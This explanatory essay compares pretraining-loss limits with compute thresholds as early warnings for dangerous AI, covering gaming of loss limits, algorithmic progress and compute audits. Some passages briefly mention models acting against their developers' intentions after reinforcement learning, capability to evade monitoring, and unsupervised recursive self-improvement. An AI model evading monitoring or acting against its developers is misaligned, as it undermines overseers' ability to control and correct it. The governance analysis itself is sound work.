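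If leading companies are similar, a limit on loss could at most halve their pace. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to them, especially under a limit, because post-training and longer reasoning would then be the only ways left to improve. Developers would presumably put more money into both, which is a reason to expect their pace to fall by less than half.

Neither Epoch's capability index nor a similar one from METR shows a break in 2026 that matches the one in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason for longer before answering, and progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly moves. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of tokens in different proportions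 over time. METR published this as a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

If the hypothesis is correct, an observer of OpenAI who relied on loss would have been misled twice. From 2023 to late 2025, loss hardly moved while reasoning models made large gains. In 2026, it dropped sharply while the capability indices kept rising at about the same pace. The second case is less certain because capability scores have no fixed unit, as Lewis argued, so a steady rise in points could hide a faster rise in what the models can do.

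### Gaming a limit and storing up progress

The second drawback Kaplan names is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Changing how it trains the model could be enough and would cost almost nothing, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z, which someone could surely build. It would give zero probability to every token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, and the model would pass any perplexity limit. An auditor would notice this at once, but there are probably subtler versions.

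Proponents would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as cheating, because a company might have good reasons to switch to predicting several tokens at once or to change its tokenizer.

Heim and Koessler rated loss as hard to game compared with tests of capability, and Davidmanheim likewise thinks the perplexity of a base model would be harder to game than most other plausible measures. Neither view shows that loss is harder to game than compute. A developer can worsen a model's loss by planting one flaw in the model, but can lower its FLOP count only by using less compute or hiding some of it.

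Another objection is that a limit on loss stops companies from training better base models but not from working out how to train them. Larsen and colleagues expect companies to keep finding better methods and to hold them in reserve. Someone could leak or steal these methods, and if the limit ended or one company broke it, companies could very quickly make up the lost progress. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, gives this as a reason to reject limits on models altogether. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research or require a delay before they deploy new models.

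Larsen and colleagues reply that almost any slowdown builds up a backlog of unused progress. Companies that move compute away from research, for instance, can move it back. The backlog does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. A limit on loss also leaves a smaller backlog than a limit on overall capability, because post-training can continue. They would still prefer to also restrict research on pretraining methods.

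That answer depends on post-training remaining available, which is the subject of Kaplan's third drawback. If companies can no longer improve their base models, they will put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments (simulated tasks with automatic rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

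Two days before Kaplan's post, Larsen and colleagues had written that progress outside pretraining made the proposal incomplete, but not bad. They thought a first standard would make it easier to add limits on post-training later. But they also found it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still more capable systems while staying under the limit. If so, the dangerous capability would arrive before any base model reached the limit.

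They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it. Pachocki did not say who that third party would be.

### How much warning time loss gives up

A developer knows the final loss only when pretraining ends, and gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. A rule based on the final loss therefore gives notice at least three or four months later than one based on planned compute.

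Forecasting pretraining loss from small trial runs can recover much of the warning time lost by waiting to measure it. Because the trial runs use the developer's new methods, the forecast accounts for algorithmic progress, which a FLOP count does not. But the forecast depends on the quality of the developer's experiments, and a regulator would have to take the developer's word or repeat them, whereas it can check compute with a cloud company.

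The developer can also measure loss at intervals during the run and stop training before the loss reaches the limit, but outsiders would learn of the danger only if the developer told them.

Pretraining loss can still be measured before post-training starts, so it is available earlier than the measures Kaplan wants to add: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. However, each base model has only one pretraining loss, so an alarm based on it would not go off when a company builds a stronger model by giving an existing one more reinforcement learning.

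## The view that compute no longer gives usable warning

Pachocki would still use a single number as the alarm, but a different one. Other critics doubt that training compute gives usable warning at all, for two separate reasons, and a person can accept either without the other. Some argue that a model's training compute no longer indicates how capable it is. If that is the only problem, a better measure of capability would repair the alarm. Others argue that even a perfect measure of general capability would not show where danger begins, so they object to loss and benchmark scores as much as to FLOP.

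### Hooker's argument

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) made the first full case that compute no longer tracks capability. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, wrote it when the US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. No model then in use met the US threshold, and neither government had explained why it chose its number. She concluded that such thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

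Hooker's main evidence was that small models kept beating large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best scores among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. She credits better data, with duplicates and poor text removed, and techniques that add little or no training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and learning from the output of a stronger model. A new model design could also abruptly change the relation between compute and capability. She thinks it unlikely that anyone could have predicted what came after 2012 from a trend fitted to earlier designs.

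However, these comparisons count parameters, which are a poor proxy for training FLOP, as Chinchilla and Qwen3-1.7B showed. A small model that beats a large one may have been trained with nearly as much compute. The examples also come from well behind the frontier. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds from the same period, conceded that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but noted that the frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". To warn of the first dangerous model, compute has to identify the leading models but doesn't have to rank the ones behind them.

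Hooker's point about what happens after training is harder to answer. Developers can let a model look up documents while it answers, or accept a whole book in a prompt, with almost no extra training FLOP. If a user can paste sensitive biological data into the prompt, she argues, the FLOP count may become irrelevant. She also examined the only specialised threshold then in force, the executive order's 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it by a factor of six, and she saw no clear sign that such models were riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

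Nearly two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeated much of her case and called algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to choose between compute thresholds and capability thresholds, because they would use capability tests to supplement compute thresholds. Their argument supports using compute as a filter, which can be useful despite many of Hooker's exceptions. But compute would give no warning of the first dangerous model if that model were one of those exceptions.

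### Kaplan's statement about 10^26 FLOP

In 2025 Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog.

Kaplan returned to the subject on December 4, 2026, in the article that contained Anthropic's loss curve. He wrote that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many had used far less. According to 机器之心's account of his reasoning, better methods have driven so much of the recent growth in capability that a model's total training compute is now a much worse indicator of its strength than its pretraining loss. He also predicts that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single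 run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research.

Two American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. This would bring Anthropic's own models back into scope, but it would also include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. A threshold that a model of that age exceeds is of little help in identifying which new training runs are dangerous.

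Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Spending figures are consistent with this. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for Epoch AI, estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of the hardware cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, $70 million, is less than 1% of that quarter's spending. Even if the true cost is several times higher, a single run of that size is a small and unrepresentative part of what the company does with its chips.

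### How far the statement reaches

Readers immediately disagreed about the implications. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed to a clarification that the figure includes post-training, and called the news very bad for most proposed international agreements, which rely on verifying compute. Plan A, one such proposal, would let researchers share better algorithms openly, on the assumption that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10^26 FLOP or less is enough to train a frontier model, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to do it. Another commenter concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumes and that a pause could not last as long.

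Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI training runs, replied to backslashN that the claim covers "most" of the year's Claude models, so it is consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 FLOP for its largest, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. The models trained with less would then be some of the smaller Opus releases. He adds that the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods developed since then cut the compute needed by a factor of three, repeating it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the later Fable 5.2 would take more. He guesses that Anthropic's next, larger model, whose pretraining the company has postponed, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

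Nesov's numbers are guesses from prices and chip speeds, and the announcement had just led him to halve his estimate of the compute behind the Claude Opus 4 models. But his reading of the wording is sound, and it weakens the most alarming interpretation. If the strongest models are still above the threshold, compute can still be used to identify the leaders, as Transformer said. This also fits Anthropic's report that the larger base models in its current range are stronger.

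The statement is a stronger objection to a fixed compute threshold. On Nesov's assumptions, one more threefold gain in methods would reduce the compute needed for a Fable 5 equivalent to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A government that had set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because Fable-class models were dangerous would then get no warning when another company built one. Kaplan's forecast goes further, since it would put even the leading model below the threshold, but the 2026 models do not yet support it.

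### Why no general scale shows where danger begins

Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's loss chart that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". The remark is a single sentence as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, but the argument behind it is substantial and would hold even if loss measured general capability perfectly.

A general score is an average, and a dangerous skill may account for very little of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that skill at exploiting software flaws affects one token in every 100,000 of a test text. A model without the skill gives the right token a probability of 0.01 in those places, and a model with it gives 0.9. The loss on those tokens drops from about 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss over the whole text drops by only 0.000045. At the rate OpenAI's loss fell in 2026, that is about two and a half hours of progress. The skill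 could arrive early or late without visibly changing the loss curve, and two models with the same loss could differ in whether they have it.

Experiments also can't identify the loss at which a dangerous skill appears until a model has reached it. However precisely loss can be measured, someone has to build a model with a loss of 0.70 and test it to learn that a skill appears there. The first model to cross the threshold therefore provides the data needed to set the alarm, which was supposed to go off before that model was built.

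Hooker gives evidence that this problem is practical as well as logical. Researchers have established scaling laws for pretraining loss, but attempts to predict performance on particular tasks often give murky results. Each data point requires training a whole model, so many published "laws" rest on fewer than 100 data points. Forecasts also get less accurate the further they extrapolate. Choosing the right amount of data for the next run requires a short extrapolation, but a law that must hold for years has to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. She reports that coding is an exception, with performance following a fairly regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute. The argument is therefore strongest for abilities with no such record, which prompt most of the worry about unforeseen dangers.

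Attempts to put danger on a general scale require large assumptions. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants AI companies to devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the ECI. The post starts from a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it describes as arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. The post then assumes that danger doubles with every five points and takes the Chernobyl accident, at $700 billion, as the worst nuclear disaster. Getting from the theft to Chernobyl takes seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points, which gives a score between 203 and 208.

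The author admits that the five-point rule is heavily simplified and inaccurate, yet the answer depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every 2.5 points, the same calculation would give about 187, and if it doubled every ten points, about 242. At its recent pace of 14 points a year, the ECI would take nearly four years to rise from the first figure to the second.

A general scale is still useful. Once one model has shown a dangerous ability, other developers can use its score to estimate roughly when their own models will show it. A developer may also not need a forecast if it tests each model and moves up the scale in small enough steps. But the objection applies to Kaplan's preferred index as fully as to FLOP, and a government that replaced one with the other would still have to guess where to set the threshold.

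### What the critics would watch instead

People who think training compute no longer predicts capability mostly want to measure capability directly, in finished models. Hooker proposes an index of several measures, including specialised tests for the risks a government cares about, such as help with biological weapons. Regulators would examine the top 5–10% of each year's models on that index. She compares this to the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises automatically with incomes. A relative threshold like this doesn't become outdated, but it selects the same share of models whether none of them is dangerous or all of them are.

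Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early signal and add the ECI, which he considers harder to fake. A company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. That protection is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, since a company loses few customers if its model does badly on pathogen questions. He also supports a waiting period, an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it for research on AI capabilities, so that there is time to test it.

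He says he wants to avoid unsupervised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human oversight. That explains why a second kind of measure tracks AI development inside labs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. A rising share of AI-led research could signal faster progress before any new model exists, but it would give no specific warning about biological weapons, and nobody has shown what share is too high.

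The AI Futures Project would track all of a company's compute, which follows naturally from Kaplan's view that research as a whole still depends on it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should report regularly how they use their chips and that outside auditors should check the reports. Monitoring training runs alone leaves out the experiments that make later runs more efficient. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure:

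1. The company logs every job, with the chip-hours it used, who started it, and the model and data involved.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that could not, and estimate how much hardware stood idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as unrelated to capabilities.
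4. An auditor checks the result.

In their example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. They think the basic version is too easy to cheat, for instance by labelling capabilities work as something else or by using outside chips, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. In a shorter summary of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by about a year, which they think is probably not enough on its own. The proposal is better suited to slowing progress than to giving warning, because the figures show how fast a company is advancing but not which model will be dangerous.

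Evaluators placed inside companies could supply some of the information missing from the aggregate numbers. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff, and 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. The argument for this is that companies' internal models can be stronger than their released ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the ECI, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, so a tester who waited for release would examine the weaker model. An evaluator with full access could also test a model partway through training and see the small trial runs that precede it, which would recover part of the lead time that critics give up when they abandon the FLOP count. But outside evaluators would depend on the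 company's continued permission, whereas a cloud provider can count a customer's chips without it.

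## How far models trained with equal compute differ

Kaplan thinks training compute has become a much worse guide to a model's strength than pretraining loss is. How well compute predicts capability depends on which models one compares. Capability rises steadily with compute over many years and many orders of magnitude. But rival models from the same time may differ in training compute by only a factor of three or five, and differences in method can then matter at least as much as the difference in compute.

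### Capability and the logarithm of compute

In the simplest plots, each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant amount to a model's score. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, Epoch AI, 2025) plots models' accuracy on two tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing, and some did worse because they could not follow the question format. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose by about 17 points, with much more scatter.

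Such a slope cannot hold once scores near 100%, so Ho and colleagues used the capability score that became the ECI. In their formula C = k ln F + b, F is training compute, k is the return on extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Comparing a 2023 model with a 2025 model would mix the effects of compute and methods, since the later model probably had more compute and better methods. So they estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, where b should be the same and only compute varies.

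The researchers had enough data to estimate k for three model families, all Meta's, with four models in each. The estimates were 0.18 for the original Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with a mean of 0.168. They were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Adding distilled models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which had a k of 0.15, barely changed the mean.

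At the mean value, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability. The capability score predicts fairly well how long people need for the software tasks that a model can complete. By Ho and colleagues' formula, a model that scores 0.39 units higher can complete tasks that take people about four times as long.

An independent but much rougher estimate is close to this. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* combines METR's measurements of task length with Epoch's estimates of training compute. Task length grew about fivefold for every tenfold increase in compute, or 3.2-fold among four GPT models alone. The post warns that the fivefold figure also reflects better methods, so it would overstate the effect of compute alone.

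Ho and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate. The slope rose to 0.22 because larger runs also tended to be later and use better methods. This slope gives the wrong answer whenever a developer improves its methods without scaling up, though it might seem more useful for extrapolating past trends because it includes the improvements that usually come with a larger run.

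### Converting a capability gap into compute

The formula can also be turned round. If two models share a recipe and their capability differs by ΔC, the stronger one needed exp(ΔC / k) times as much compute. The same expression gives a rough idea of how large any gap in capability is, even between models with different recipes. Here are three gaps from Ho and colleagues' scores, converted at the mean k and at the highest and lowest family estimates:

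| Gap | Units | k = 0.20 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of the ten best models, late 2025 | 0.20 | 2.7× | 3.3× | 5.3× |
| GPT-4.5 (2.09) to GPT-5 (2.65) | 0.56 | 16× | 28× | 110× |
| GPT-4 (1.60) to GPT-5 (2.65) | 1.05 | 190× | 520× | 6,300× |

The uncertainty in k matters much more for large gaps than for small ones, because the estimate depends exponentially on the gap divided by k. The highest estimate is twice the lowest for the ten best models, and 33 times the lowest for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

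This makes some forecasts much more reliable than others. A developer that plans to train with ten times more compute and the same recipe can expect a gain of between 0.28 and 0.46 units, which is a usable range. But setting an early-warning threshold requires the reverse calculation, from a dangerous level of capability to a FLOP figure. If a company knew that danger began 0.4 units above its present model, it would have to set the threshold at 7 times its present compute for a k of 0.20, 11 times for 0.168 and 28 times for 0.12. If it chose 28 times and the true figure was 7, models trained with between 7 and 28 times its present compute would be dangerous but would not trigger the warning.

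A forecast of the date is less sensitive. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, as Epoch estimates for leading runs, and methods don't improve, compute would take about 17, 20 and 28 months to grow by those three multiples.

The GPT rows of the table show how much training methods have improved. At 4.2-fold a year, the compute used in leading training runs would have grown about thirtyfold in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. With unchanged methods, the gain in capability between the two models would have required a 520-fold increase, or 190-fold by the lowest estimate. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet its gain in capability over that model was as large as a 28-fold increase in compute would have given. A forecast based on compute alone would have been for a small decline in capability.

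### Equal compute, years apart

Qwen2 72B and GPT-3.5 used roughly the same training compute, according to the same LessWrong post, but the newer Qwen model can complete much longer tasks. Denain also found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperformed older ones trained with the same compute on both accuracy tests.

Ho and colleagues measured how fast the best score rose over time among models whose compute lay within a factor of 1.4 of a reference level. The median was about 0.4 units a year, so a one-year gap between two models of equal compute makes about as much difference to the score as a tenfold difference in compute between two models of the same age. The estimates for different levels of compute ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, and many of them rest on fewer than ten models.

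Release date therefore causes much of the scatter in any plot of capability against compute that covers several years. In the LessWrong post, compute accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, and release date correlates with task length better than compute does. Release date matters less when comparing two companies' models from the same month, because both companies have had the same time to find better methods.

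### Equal compute at one date

The most informative comparison between rival companies in Ho and colleagues' data is between Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 was released about a month after Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training compute. If both models had been trained with the same recipe, GPT-5 should have scored about 0.27 units lower, but it scored 0.14 units higher, 2.65 against 2.51. It therefore scored 0.41 units above expectation, a gain that would normally require more than eleven times its actual compute. One month of general progress explains very little of that gain.

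A single pair could be unusual, and this one comes from a period when companies put very different amounts of effort into reinforcement learning. The top scores have since stayed close together. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162.

Differences in ECI score can be converted into compute through task length. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of task length. A doubling takes about 0.2 of Ho and colleagues' units, so one unit equals about 25 points. The four-point gap between Astra and Sol is therefore 0.16 units, or about 2.6 times the compute. By November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief*. Its eight-point lead over Astra corresponds to nearly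 seven times the compute. These conversions are rough, since Epoch refits the index as new benchmarks arrive.

Gaps of a few points are also close to the measurement noise. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for 2025 models are about three to five points wide. Its interval for o3 was 145.3 to 148.5, and its interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released about two weeks earlier, was 142.6 to 147.3. The two overlap, so even their order is uncertain.

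The strong overall relation between compute and capability does not help much here, because how much of the variation compute explains depends on how much compute varies. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that the correlation was weak partly because METR had selected frontier models, and that it would plausibly be much stronger among well-designed models of all sizes. Suppose that everything other than compute scatters capability with a standard deviation of 0.2 units (an invented figure, but in keeping with the gaps above), that k is 0.168, and that the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of compute. Compute then explains about 74% of the variation in capability if it varies over a thousandfold range, 24% over a tenfold range, and only 7% over a threefold range.

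The scaling trend can be real and strong even when FLOP figures are almost useless for telling which of three leading companies has the most dangerous model. The figures can still be used to distinguish those companies from a university group with a thousandth of the compute.

### Why models with equal compute differ

Part of the scatter comes from how developers use the compute. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*. They recorded details of the architecture and training data of 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. Where a developer had not fully described the training data, they generated thousands of passages from the model with an empty prompt and classified them to estimate what the data contained. They then predicted scores on 12 benchmarks, first from the number of parameters and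 training tokens alone, and then with the architecture and data details added.

The extra details improved the predictions on every benchmark, by between 3% and 28% in relative terms. These gains look modest because the largest model has ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and over a range that wide, scale is bound to account for most of the differences in performance. Among models of similar size, design should explain a larger share of the remaining differences. The sample also excludes mixtures of experts and all post-training, so it provides little evidence about how much today's finished models differ.

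Performance on a test of truthfulness seemed to follow a U-shape as models grew, and a coding test had more outliers than most benchmarks. Performance also varied with training data. Models trained on a mix with 15–25% code had the best balance between language and coding tasks, and models trained on more web text tended to be less truthful. These are associations across existing models, so some of them may reflect other practices of the developers who chose that data. Data must matter, though, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a trillion tokens of the word "the" would teach a model nothing but would take as many FLOPs to train on as a trillion tokens of good text.

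Over-training is another cause. A small model trained on far more text than the best balance of model size and data calls for, such as Qwen3-1.7B, is less capable than its FLOP count would suggest. Vladimir Nesov, in his reply to backslashN, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic also keep pretraining the same base models after their first release. If so, only some versions in each line would be well balanced, and the later ones would have used extra FLOP for smaller gains.

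Companies also prioritise different abilities. Astra scored 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores is larger than the four points that separated the top three models overall. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Greg Burnham, also of Epoch, which found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score even if it is very capable in its own field. This is the most worrying kind of difference for early warning, because that field could be a dangerous one.

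Some of the scatter may come from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. Epoch has some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Ho and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing scores on benchmarks that leading companies report with scores on benchmarks they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about a doubling of compute, but the difference was not statistically significant.

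### Errors in the compute figures

Everything so far assumes that the FLOP figures are right, but for most leading models they are outsiders' estimates, because companies keep the real numbers secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude models. He accepted that publishing this information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the matter had become too important to keep secret.

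Nesov's revision of his own figures shows how such errors arise. He had estimated about 650 billion active parameters from the price of the Claude Opus 4 models and the cost of the chips that run them. He assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP by the usual formula. After Anthropic's announcement, he lowered his guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Together, these modest-looking changes cut the estimate by a factor of four. At the mean k, a fourfold error corresponds to 0.23 units of capability, slightly more than the range across the ten best models in late 2025.

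He also changed his mind about number formats. Chips can do arithmetic on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. 8-bit arithmetic is less precise, but it is about twice as fast on older Nvidia chips and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Two runs with the same FLOP count may therefore have used very different amounts of hardware, and an outsider estimating FLOPs from the number of chips has to guess the format.

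Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate. While a model generates answers to learn from, chips spend much of their time moving data instead of calculating. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that they would reach about 12% of their rated speed, compared with roughly 40% in pretraining. By that estimate, someone who calculated this stage's FLOP from the number of chips and their running time would overstate it about threefold by assuming the pretraining rate. This mattered little when EU officials drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

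Random errors in compute estimates make compute look like a worse predictor of capability than it is. Consistently overestimating or underestimating one company's compute is worse, because it distorts comparisons between companies. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, they have also underestimated how much capability Anthropic gets from each FLOP. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he says the company cannot see their data.

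The models that matter most for early warning are most often missing from the plots. Denain's plot leaves out OpenAI's o1 and many other top performers because they have no compute estimate, and the LessWrong post has no figures for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4. Ho and colleagues' fit ends in late 2025, and updating it would require FLOP figures that companies have not published. Anthropic's statement gives only an upper limit, 10^26 FLOP, for "most" of its 2026 models. Claude Fable 5.2 has a capability score of 174, but anyone placing it on the same chart would have to guess its compute.

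## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Qwen2 72B used roughly the same training compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks, so a developer today could match GPT-3.5 with far less compute than OpenAI used. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the name a bit of a misnomer, since better data counts as much as better algorithms. The speed of this progress determines how long a FLOP threshold keeps covering the models its drafters had in mind.

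### Why the estimates differ

The drop in required compute is usually expressed as a multiplier. If a new method needs 10^24 FLOP to match what an old one achieved with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the gain is threefold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and several co-authors at Epoch AI, gives the best-known early estimate. It used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets, and found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance had halved every eight or nine months. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year, which people usually round to three. Other approaches gave similar estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated a factor of about 3.5 a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists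 the Epoch figure alongside Dario Amodei's guess of about four and an estimate of about three based on falling prices.

The 2024 study measured only how well models predicted text, so it left out gains from post-training. Ho and colleagues could include those gains in their 2025 work on the capability score behind the ECI. Using their mean k of 0.168 from the Llama families, they found that b, the quality of the methods, rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

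The range around this figure runs from 1 to 50, mostly because k is uncertain. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must have caused more of the observed improvement. The Llama 2 family, where compute seemed to matter most, implies a fall of about 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies 20×. The limits of 1 and 50 are the outer ends of the two families' confidence intervals, so neither is likely.

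Ho and colleagues also looked at the models with the highest b at each date, which are the most efficient but not always the most capable. Among these, the compute requirement fell by a factor of about nine per year, with estimates from 3 to 40. This figure is more relevant to a regulator who wants to know when a developer could first train a dangerous model while staying under a FLOP threshold, because that developer would probably be an efficient one.

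Studies of catching up, in which a follower matches a capability that someone else has already reached, find even faster rates. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a figure equal to the top of the range that Barnett cites. Commenters objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time, both of which would make the newer, smaller models look better than they are.

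### How long a FLOP threshold lasts

If the compute requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first took F₀ FLOP takes F₀ / g^t after t years. Here is what happens to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP:

| Fall per year | After one year | After two years | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
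| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 9× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 50× | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the low end of the published range, 1×, the compute needed would not fall, so legislators could set a threshold once and leave it. At the high end, 50×, the capability would need only 4 × 10^22 FLOP after two years, about a twelfth of what the participants in Covenant-72B pooled over the internet, and the threshold would become useless before most legislatures could amend it.

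Even without the extremes, the projections differ by a factor of 25 after two years. The central estimates from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, 4× and 20× a year, reduce a requirement of 10^26 FLOP to 6.3 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP respectively.

Anthropic wants American states to lower their threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, that would offset about 15 months of progress (last column), and the states would then have to lower the threshold again.

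### Better data or better models

Every row of the table relies on the assumption that a gain measured in one setting holds in all others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to find where the gains come from. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public collection of training text. They trained combinations of the two at different scales, up to 10^19 FLOP. Since loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. Benchmark scoring adds noise, so they repeated some of the training runs.

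Over six years, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient at 10^19 FLOP, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could have one without the other. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year, which is well below the other estimates.

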